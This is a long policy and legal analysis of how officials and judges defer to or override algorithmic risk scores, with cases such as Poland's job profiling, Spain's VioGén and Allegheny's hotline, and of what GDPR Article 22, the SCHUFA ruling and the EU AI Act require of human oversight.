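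Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. They evidently knew they could, because 49.3% of them had done so at least once. But each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. If writing a justification took another five minutes, changing a profile would have roughly doubled the time spent on that person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. A later study by the same two researchers, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), puts corrections below 4%.

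There is evidence that the low rate was not simply a sign of good profiles. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes. Many counsellors therefore followed a tool they did not believe in, and training on the dangers of trusting computers would have taught them little.

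The ministry tuned the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. It made no statistical estimate of anyone's chances of finding work. A counsellor who accepted profile III was therefore accepting a decision about how to divide the budget, although it was presented as a finding about the individual.

But the 0.58% also understates what counsellors controlled, because they chose the answers that went into the formula. The list of 22 obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person some counsellors ticked "too much competition", and others ticked "health restrictions" or a lack of job-seeking skills. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The unemployed person did not see the list or the counsellor's choice.

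Officials had therefore shifted from overriding the tool's result, which left a record and a reason, to using their judgement when they entered the data, which left neither. AlgorithmWatch reports that some offices treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at overrides would have missed most of this. The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which personal data the tool used.

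### Spanish risk ratings that can only go up

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and the system covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. The software adds up the weighted answers and gives one of five risk ratings, from negligible to extreme. Women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls, while those with the highest rating get round-the-clock protection.

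Police officers using VioGén may raise its rating but never lower it. They leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later in a New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system", but its audit at one point misstates the figure as 95% of *officers*, which is a much stronger claim.

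The 95% is hard to interpret because officers can't lower ratings, so an officer who thinks a rating is too high is counted as accepting it. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, gave ABC News a more favourable explanation, saying that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it and that it reduces the bias in their own judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the system performs reasonably well, but that few police have training in gender violence and some follow the result blindly. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the ratings more when the pandemic increased their workload. If that is right, experience can't be the whole explanation, because the tool had not become more accurate.

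Ministry sources told elDiario.es that the Eticas audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when there had been more than five million risk evaluations. This is a fair objection to generalising from the women's experiences in the audit, but it does not apply to the 95% figure, which came from elsewhere.

The Times found ratings for 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk, the levels that bring the least help. But about 83% of all active cases had those ratings in 2024. By a rough calculation, cases with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to end in a killing, even though those women received more protection. The calculation compares deaths reported from 2010 to 2022 with a single later count of cases, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The ministry also says that some of the killings happened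 more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner. The ratings probably carry information, and police who ignored them might protect the wrong women.

Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. An officer entered her answers, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired during the questioning and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the Times that the police never interviewed them.

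The officer in such a case has little information with which to challenge the rating, because it is based on answers the officer has just entered. To find a reason to raise it, the officer would have to talk to the neighbours or the school, but in some places a single officer handles the cases of more than 100 women.

The rating then influences people who never saw the form. When Hemid's brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because the risk was low. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police, but relied partly on the same interview.

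The label "low" is also misleading. About 14% of women rated low have reported further harm, as have 8% of those rated negligible. The designers set the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form partly to match the resources available for protection. As in Poland, an official who accepts the label also accepts someone else's view of how much the state can provide.

VioGén had 106,992 active cases in November 2026 (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). A month earlier, the Madrid region had asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was similar in 2021, at 0.85%. The Interior Ministry is now preparing a revised protocol with new risk factors based on dozens of murders and attempted murders (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima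 nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*). The revision may improve the ratings, but it won't give officers more time to question them.

Catalonia's prisons use a comparable tool, RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things, and informs decisions on leave and parole. Staff complete the assessment and may change the result. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they did so in 3.2% of cases.

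### Unexplained flags and one-sided explanations

The UK Home Office uses a tool to identify and prioritise immigration cases. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) classes it as a simple rule-based system. In 2024 the British press reported on training material that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials reportedly had to give a written explanation if they rejected one of the tool's recommendations, but not if they accepted it.

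Having to give reasons for overrides might have stopped some of the poorer ones by bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, most of whom made worse choices than the algorithm. But the rule also discourages good overrides. An official with a full queue may well accept a recommendation they are 60% sure is wrong rather than give reasons for rejecting it. The reports show that officials had this incentive, but not how often they acted on it.

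In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to identify possible fraud. The algorithm gave higher scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Cofone notes that the civil servants who checked flagged claims had no information about why they had been flagged. If reviewers had known that nationality had raised a score, they could have discounted it. Without that information, they had to search the whole file for something wrong, and a missing receipt might seem to confirm the suspicion.

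Cofone puts the number of wrongly accused families at more than 26,000, but not all of them were harmed because officials failed to question an algorithm. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents through their childcare agencies, and it reclaimed the entire allowance from parents who could not document part of their costs. A reviewer who rejected every bad flag would have spared some families, but not those the authority pursued in other ways.

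### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score on its child-welfare hotline since 2016. A call screener takes a report of suspected abuse or neglect, looks up the family in county records and sees a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether the county should investigate.

A technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this without knowing about the fault because they could see the correct history in the county's data systems, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October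 2020)* explains in its summary.

This result alone would not show that screeners used the score well. A screener who never looked at the score would also agree with it less often when it was wrong, because a wrong score is further from the facts she relies on. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived. Screeners seem to have given some weight to both the score and the records, which is roughly what the four conditions for effective authority require.

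In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions from the same hotline. If the county had followed the score alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points with screeners deciding. In interviews, screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the score's limitations.

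The study shows that these officials did not simply reproduce the score's pattern in their decisions. It does not show that the tool reduced the racial gap, because it compares their decisions with those of a hypothetical hotline without screeners, rather than with those of screeners who had no score. It is less clear whether the screeners' changes made the decisions more accurate.

### Why screeners could disagree

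The most obvious difference is how much information officials have that is independent of the score. An Allegheny screener has the family's records and also the caller's account, which the score does not use. A Polish counsellor or a Spanish officer mostly has the answers that produced the score. If the official's judgment and the score rest on the same five-minute interview, the judgment adds little, however conscientious the official is.

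However, information is only useful to officials who have time to consult it. Caseload may explain why Polish counsellors left profiles they knew to be wrong unchanged, since they had no easy way to act on what they knew. Allegheny's screeners departed from the score even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval, so having to justify an override does not necessarily stop officials from making one. The requirement probably does most harm where interviews last five minutes and staff expect the supervisor to hold the override against them. A supervisor who reviews an override at the time may even make it easier, because she then shares responsibility for it.

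Officers rarely raise VioGén's ratings, although doing so should help protect them from blame. A missed case of domestic violence can end in a death and a public scandal, whereas an unnecessary patrol only takes up police time. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". But Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, thinks that people get the blame when the system fails, because they should have monitored it.

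Both may be right about different people. The public blames the police, but an individual officer who accepted the official rating can say she followed procedure. González Escarraman's family won its case against the state in 2020. The difference in blame was clearer in Poland, where a wrong profile was the ministry's mistake but a wrong override was the counsellor's. Albright gives a similar explanation for the Kentucky bail judges, who could point to a recommendation if a release went badly.

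It also matters whether officials see only flagged cases. Allegheny's screeners handle callers' reports whatever the score, so they regularly see families with low scores. Dutch reviewers saw flagged claims. Suppose families with dual nationality make 10% of all claims but 40% of the flagged ones. A reviewer who sees only flagged claims meets these families four times as often as she would in a random sample, and may come to associate them with fraud. She never sees the many similar families who claimed correctly and weren't flagged. The DWP's practice of mixing random cases into the referrals for Universal Credit advances would help, provided reviewers can't tell which cases are random.

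### Officials and judges compared

Set side by side, the rates suggest that judges are far more independent than officials. They also measure different acts.

| Who decides | Departures from the output | What counts as a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job counsellors | 0.6% | Changing the proposed profile |
| Catalan prison staff | 3% | Changing the risk rating |
| Spanish police | About 5% | Raising the risk rating |
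| Dane County commissioners | 24% | Deciding against the recommendation on bail |
| Judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% of advice to release, 54% of advice to detain | Deciding against the recommendation |
| Utah judges | 52% | Deciding against the recommendation on bail |

The officials in the first three rows depart from the output by changing it, while the judges leave the score unchanged and decide differently from what it suggests. If only changes to the output count as overrides, a Spanish officer who left a rating at "low" but telephoned the woman every day would count as following VioGén, even though the officer had used her own judgement about what the woman needed. Commissioners in Dane County would have an override rate of zero, because court staff calculate the PSA and nobody asks the commissioners to correct it.

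Some of the gap is probably real. The Utah judges went against the PSA more than half the time without a hearing, so the gap is unlikely to come only from what judges learn in hearings that the score leaves out. These judges had less information than an Allegheny screener and no more than many police officers, but they had a settled and much harsher view of bail, and the standing to act on it. A job counsellor is in a weaker position when the ministry's software keeps a log on her, even if she knows more about the person.

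A low override rate doesn't prove over-reliance either, since officers might have chosen most of the same ratings without the software. The published VioGén figures don't show whether they would have. Only the Polish evidence goes further, because researchers there found counsellors who disagreed with the software's result but accepted it anyway.

Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group for VioGén impossible on legal, ethical and social grounds. Agudo suggested to the Times that people should state their decision before they see the computer's. This would not require a control group, because every woman would still get a rating. The ministry would learn how often its officers had seen a danger that the software rated as low.

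## When does the law treat a decision as automated although a person took part?

Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 1% of the profiles their software proposed, but a counsellor took part in every case. European data protection law gives people special protection against decisions based solely on automated processing. That protection does not apply if a counsellor who accepts nearly every proposed profile still counts as making the decision. Otherwise, the agency needs specific legal grounds for automating it.

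### From a French statute to Article 22

France adopted an early version of the rule on 6 January 1978. Under the statute, judges could not base a decision assessing human behaviour, even in part, on an automated personality profile. Administrative agencies and private companies could use a profile, as long as it was not their only basis. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) understates the restriction on judges by describing the rule as a ban on court decisions that assess human behaviour solely by automated processing.

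Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive generalised the weaker version, giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them. Explaining a draft of the directive in 1992, the European Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result. This problem, known as automation bias, arises only when a person takes part, but the word "solely" left most such cases outside the rule.

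The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the rule and explicitly mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police and criminal courts, so a European counterpart of the American bail tools would mostly fall under that directive.

### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

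Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives only two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A fraud flag that delays a benefit payment by a day might not qualify, even though the delay matters to someone with no money for food.

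The GDPR allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Public agencies will usually need the second exception, because a benefit claim is not a contract and an applicant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

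The right to human intervention brings in a person after an automated decision. An official who reviews a contested refusal with the system's output still on her screen can defer to that output as easily as an official who sees it before the first decision. Her review therefore needs the same scrutiny as human involvement in the first decision.

### Token involvement

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" on every output. The Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection authorities, said in guidelines adopted in October 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

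Like the conditions for effective authority set out earlier, these requirements cover information, competence and power. They set no minimum time for a review, which was what the Polish counsellors lacked most. The counsellors would also be hard to classify under the guidelines. They almost never changed a profile, but they had actual influence over it because they chose most of the answers that produced it, sometimes to get a particular result.

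The sensible reading of "actual influence" is that the official's examination of the file could have changed the result, even if it didn't. It would be odd to call an official's decisions automated just because she studied every file and agreed with the model each time. An auditor can check whether her examination could have changed the result only by finding out what she does when the file and the output conflict.

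The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, and interpreted "decision" more broadly than the guidelines had.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that SCHUFA's production of the score could itself be an automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

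The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but it would not have to explain the score because it would not have made a decision.

Suppose a contractor supplies the benefits agency with the score of 87. If the official draws strongly on it, the *SCHUFA* reasoning suggests that the contractor has already made an automated decision, even if the official signs the refusal herself. The judgment concerned contracts between private parties, so its extension to benefits is likely but not settled. The position is less clear if the agency calculates the score itself, because one body then holds both the score and the explanation, and the gap that worried the Court does not arise. But it would be strange if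 an agency could remove an applicant's protection by moving the software in-house.

Under *SCHUFA*, whether a credit score counts as an automated decision is a question of fact about how much it influences the lender. The same score could be an automated decision when it goes to a lender that follows it and only information when it goes to one that does not. A credit agency therefore has to know what its customers do with its scores, because it cannot tell from its software alone whether it is making automated decisions.

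The Court set no threshold for "strongly". If lawyers used the measure of influence defined earlier, they could at least argue about whether a value of 0.5 is strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That finding is closer to an agreement rate than to a measure of influence, since the rate would be the same if the banks had refused those applicants anyway because of their low incomes.

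The rate at which officials agree with a tool can mislead a court about how much they relied on it. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the PSA nearly as often when they had not seen it as when they had, but a court that knew only the rate for cases where they had seen it might conclude that they drew strongly on the tool.

*SCHUFA* also covers officials whose involvement is more than token. An official might read the whole file, understand the score's weaknesses and still follow the score because the model has a better record than she does. Her review is meaningful under the guidelines, which are mainly about whether a person examined the case. But *SCHUFA* is about how much weight the score had in the end, so her decision to draw strongly on it can bring the score within Article 22, even if she had good reasons to trust it.

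### Explaining the logic

People subject to such decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Disclosing a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but telling the person how much different data about them would have changed the result might be.

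For the hostel resident, an explanation of that kind could be that her score would have been 30 instead of 87 if no earlier claimant had given the same address. She would then know to send the tenancy agreement. A general statement that the model uses "address history" would not help her much.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. An organisation that considers part of the explanation secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

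This right depends largely on whether the decision counts as automated. If the official's involvement means that Article 22 does not cover the refusal, the resident may never learn that the shared address made her look like a fraudster.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those with persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing from the platform while their accounts were deactivated.

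The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine was about 46% of that maximum. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, states in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

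The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive. It does little to settle how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that they "should have been looked at first by a human being". Just looking at a decision might not be enough under the 2017 guidelines, but the regulator did not have to consider that.

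The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed the question more directly in April 2023, in a separate case about drivers whom Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to prove what its reviewers had done, which would be difficult without records of individual reviews.

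### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by purely automated means if they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and allow them to contest the result. The change therefore has less effect on what a benefit applicant can do after a refusal than on whether the agency needed special grounds to automate the decision.

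Under Article 22A, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new Act.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, explains "meaningful" in more practical terms in its guidance on AI and data protection. It says reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority to go against the output. The recruitment manager described earlier, who only glanced at the candidates marked red before rejecting them, would not meet this standard.

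The table shows how EU and UK law would probably treat four ways of refusing the hostel resident's claim, assuming that a contractor supplies the score and that the reasoning in *SCHUFA* extends to benefits. *SCHUFA* was decided after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

| How the refusal happens | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the claim and nobody looks at it | Automated, so unlawful without an exception | Automated, so lawful with safeguards |
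| An official signs every refusal above 80 without opening the file | Same, because her involvement is a token | Same, because her involvement is not meaningful |
| An official reads the file but lets the 87 decide | The score itself may be an automated decision | Probably a human decision, without the safeguards |
| An official telephones the hostel and decides on what she learns | Human decision | Human decision |

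### Strong influence without safeguards

The third row shows a gap in the UK rules. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) discusses what the legal scholar Oliver Butler calls "augmented" decision-making, in which AI supplies a recommendation or initial classification and a person acts on it. Article 22C does not cover these decisions if the human involvement is meaningful, even when the AI materially influences the outcome.

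The gap could affect many people. Suppose officials refuse 70% of files labelled high-risk and would refuse 20% of the same files if they were labelled low-risk. Of 1,000 applicants labelled high-risk, 700 are refused, about 500 of them because of the label. If the officials read the files and exercise some judgement, Article 22C gives none of those 500 a right to learn about the automated part of the decision or to comment on it.

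An applicant refused by software alone would have these rights, so she may be better informed than one refused by an official who gave the score great weight. This also creates an awkward incentive, because an agency can avoid the safeguards by making its officials' involvement just meaningful enough, without making them any less dependent on the model.

There is a case for drawing the line at meaningful involvement. An official who has examined a claim can give reasons for refusing it, and the applicant keeps any ordinary right of appeal. Extending Article 22C to every decision that a computer influences might also cover decisions by a caseworker who used a search engine. The case is weakest when the official has read the file but the score still decided the outcome, because the applicant would then benefit most from challenging the score. A court might treat some of these decisions as automated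 because of the requirement to consider the role of profiling, though it would have to stretch the word "meaningful".

Other law provides some protection when Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The public authority remains legally responsible for the decision, and Huq argues that the authority's common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries should extend to the reliability of the AI system. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not Article 22 applies.

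### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may soon change Article 22 too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to data and privacy laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also have let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

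EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of digital rights groups, objects that this change turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention as a formality. The three exceptions would have stayed in place, so the first change might have mainly affected how courts resolved doubtful cases. The change to the contract exception was more concrete. Under the proposal, a lender that employs loan officers would no longer have needed to show that only software could make the decision, which it can hardly argue today.

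By March 2026, the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had dropped the amendment from their first compromise text, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported with approval. Their second text, in April, restored a milder version. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note on that text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it kept the prohibition and did not change the wording of the three exceptions. The looser reading of "necessary" moved to the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

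The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft dated 21 May, kept this approach. Its preamble states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, but should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods. Lenders and online platforms would gain much of what the Commission had offered them, but the article would still begin with the individual's right.

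The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors considered an earlier text without adopting it. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should reach its position in February. Until the two sides agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

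Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts from April and May would remove the word "solely", so disputes about token reviewers and strong reliance on scores would continue. A wider exception for contracts might make some of these disputes rarer in business, since a company that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to employ someone just to approve the system's decisions. It would do little to reduce disputes over benefit claims, because an agency without a law authorising automation would still have to show that its officials were really deciding.

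## What does the law require of human overseers?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a decision counts as automated, and nobody can determine that until an official has handled the case. The EU's AI Act imposes duties earlier. The company that develops a system (the provider) must build it so that people can oversee it, and the agency that uses it (the deployer) must assign suitable people to oversee it. Canada and the United States have comparable rules for their federal agencies.

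### Which systems the AI Act covers

The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping judges interpret facts or apply the law to a case. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only runs rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Poland's profiling formula, even though counsellors almost never changed the formula's results.

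A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement removes the protection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

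The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler then investigates. The flag exposes the claimant to scrutiny and delay whatever the case handler concludes. A model like the DWP's would therefore be high-risk in the EU.

A listed system can be exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence decisions and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines require a narrow reading of these exemptions. Systems that profile individuals never qualify, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems*. A system that gives a person a fraud score, such as the 87, therefore cannot be exempt.

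The exemption is hardest to defend for summaries. In the European Commission's view, a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits case handler is exempt, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a busy handler may read only the summary. Her knowledge of the case would then depend on a tool whose provider is exempt from the duties meant to guard against over-reliance.

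The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* is stricter about text in its examples for courts. A tool that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims. Software that transcribes hearings is outside the high-risk listing, but could fall within it if it also selects the key arguments. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file is exempt if it only points out factual questions the draft has missed and doesn't suggest answers. The judge has already reached a view by then, so the tool has less influence on it.

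### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 mainly imposes duties on providers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that they must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions. For example, a benefits official would need to know if the model treats a shared address as a sign of fraud. An inspector could check whether the system's instructions mention this, then ask officials about it. Language models are harder to understand in this way. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's technical requirements into questions for developers. They warn that developers who build on another company's model may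 lack the information to answer these questions, which also makes oversight harder for the deployer.

The AI Act expects overseers to **stay aware of automation bias**, but awareness offers limited protection. The researchers in the knee trial had warned the clinicians about over-reliance, and wrong diagnoses from the AI still misled some of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce the official's caseload of thirty files.

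Overseers must **interpret the output correctly**. An official who sees a score of 87 needs to know whether it is a probability of fraud or a rank. If it is a rank, it means only that the claim looks riskier than 87% of claims. If only 2% of all claims were fraudulent, at most 2 of the 13 highest-ranked claims in every hundred could be fraudulent, so most people with scores of 87 or higher would be honest.

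Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation". A rule like VioGén's, which lets officers raise a rating but never lower it, would be hard to reconcile with that. But the power to override may have little effect in practice. Polish counsellors had it and hardly ever used it. They also lacked time, which Article 14 does not mention.

Overseers must be able to **interrupt the system** so that it halts in a safe state. This requirement fits a machine better than a benefits office, where a caseworker may notice that the model flags every claim from a hostel but only a manager can switch it off. Switching it off could also leave a queue of unpaid claims, which is not a safe state, so the agency would need another way to process them.

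Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check compliance by counting the confirmations. The Act has no comparable rule for court or benefits decisions.

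### What the agency must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of an agency that deploys an AI system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

"Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on caseloads and lets agencies organise their own resources. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often use an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart might show that an official has authority over the fraud score, but not that she has ten minutes to read the file. The logs may not show this either, because they record what the AI system did.

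A July 2026 change also weakened a more general duty. Organisations must now support their staff in developing AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

### What applicants can learn

Under Article 26, agencies must tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make a decision about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a further right to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

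Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, without the word "solely". It should therefore help the hostel resident even if an official read her whole file and then relied on the 87 to decide. The UK's safeguards would probably not apply in that case. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent one. That seems too pessimistic for decisions with real human involvement, because the GDPR right may not apply to them.

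But the agency writes the explanation only after the decision. It could accurately describe the fraud score as one of several factors without revealing that the official would have paid the claim if the score had been low.

### When the duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. It left the text of Articles 14, 26 and 86 unchanged. The new dates are:

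- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including courts and public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** for older systems intended for public authorities.

A system already in use when the rules begin to apply is otherwise exempt until its design changes significantly. A benefits agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

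The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its date. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems do not apply until December 2027. If an applicant claimed an explanation today, the agency could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

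### What the EU Court expects of a review

The Court of Justice had already described individual human review in more detail in June 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*. The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passenger records to national units. The units compare the records with police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. An officer must review each match individually before the unit passes it on.

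The Court held that member states must give these officers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes and whether it is discriminatory. Units must document the processing so that others can check its lawfulness. If the officer's finding conflicts with the automated result, the authorities that receive the case must prefer the officer's finding where appropriate.

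The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. It reasoned that an opaque system might make it impossible to understand why a passenger matched, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The same opacity also makes it hard for the officer to check a match.

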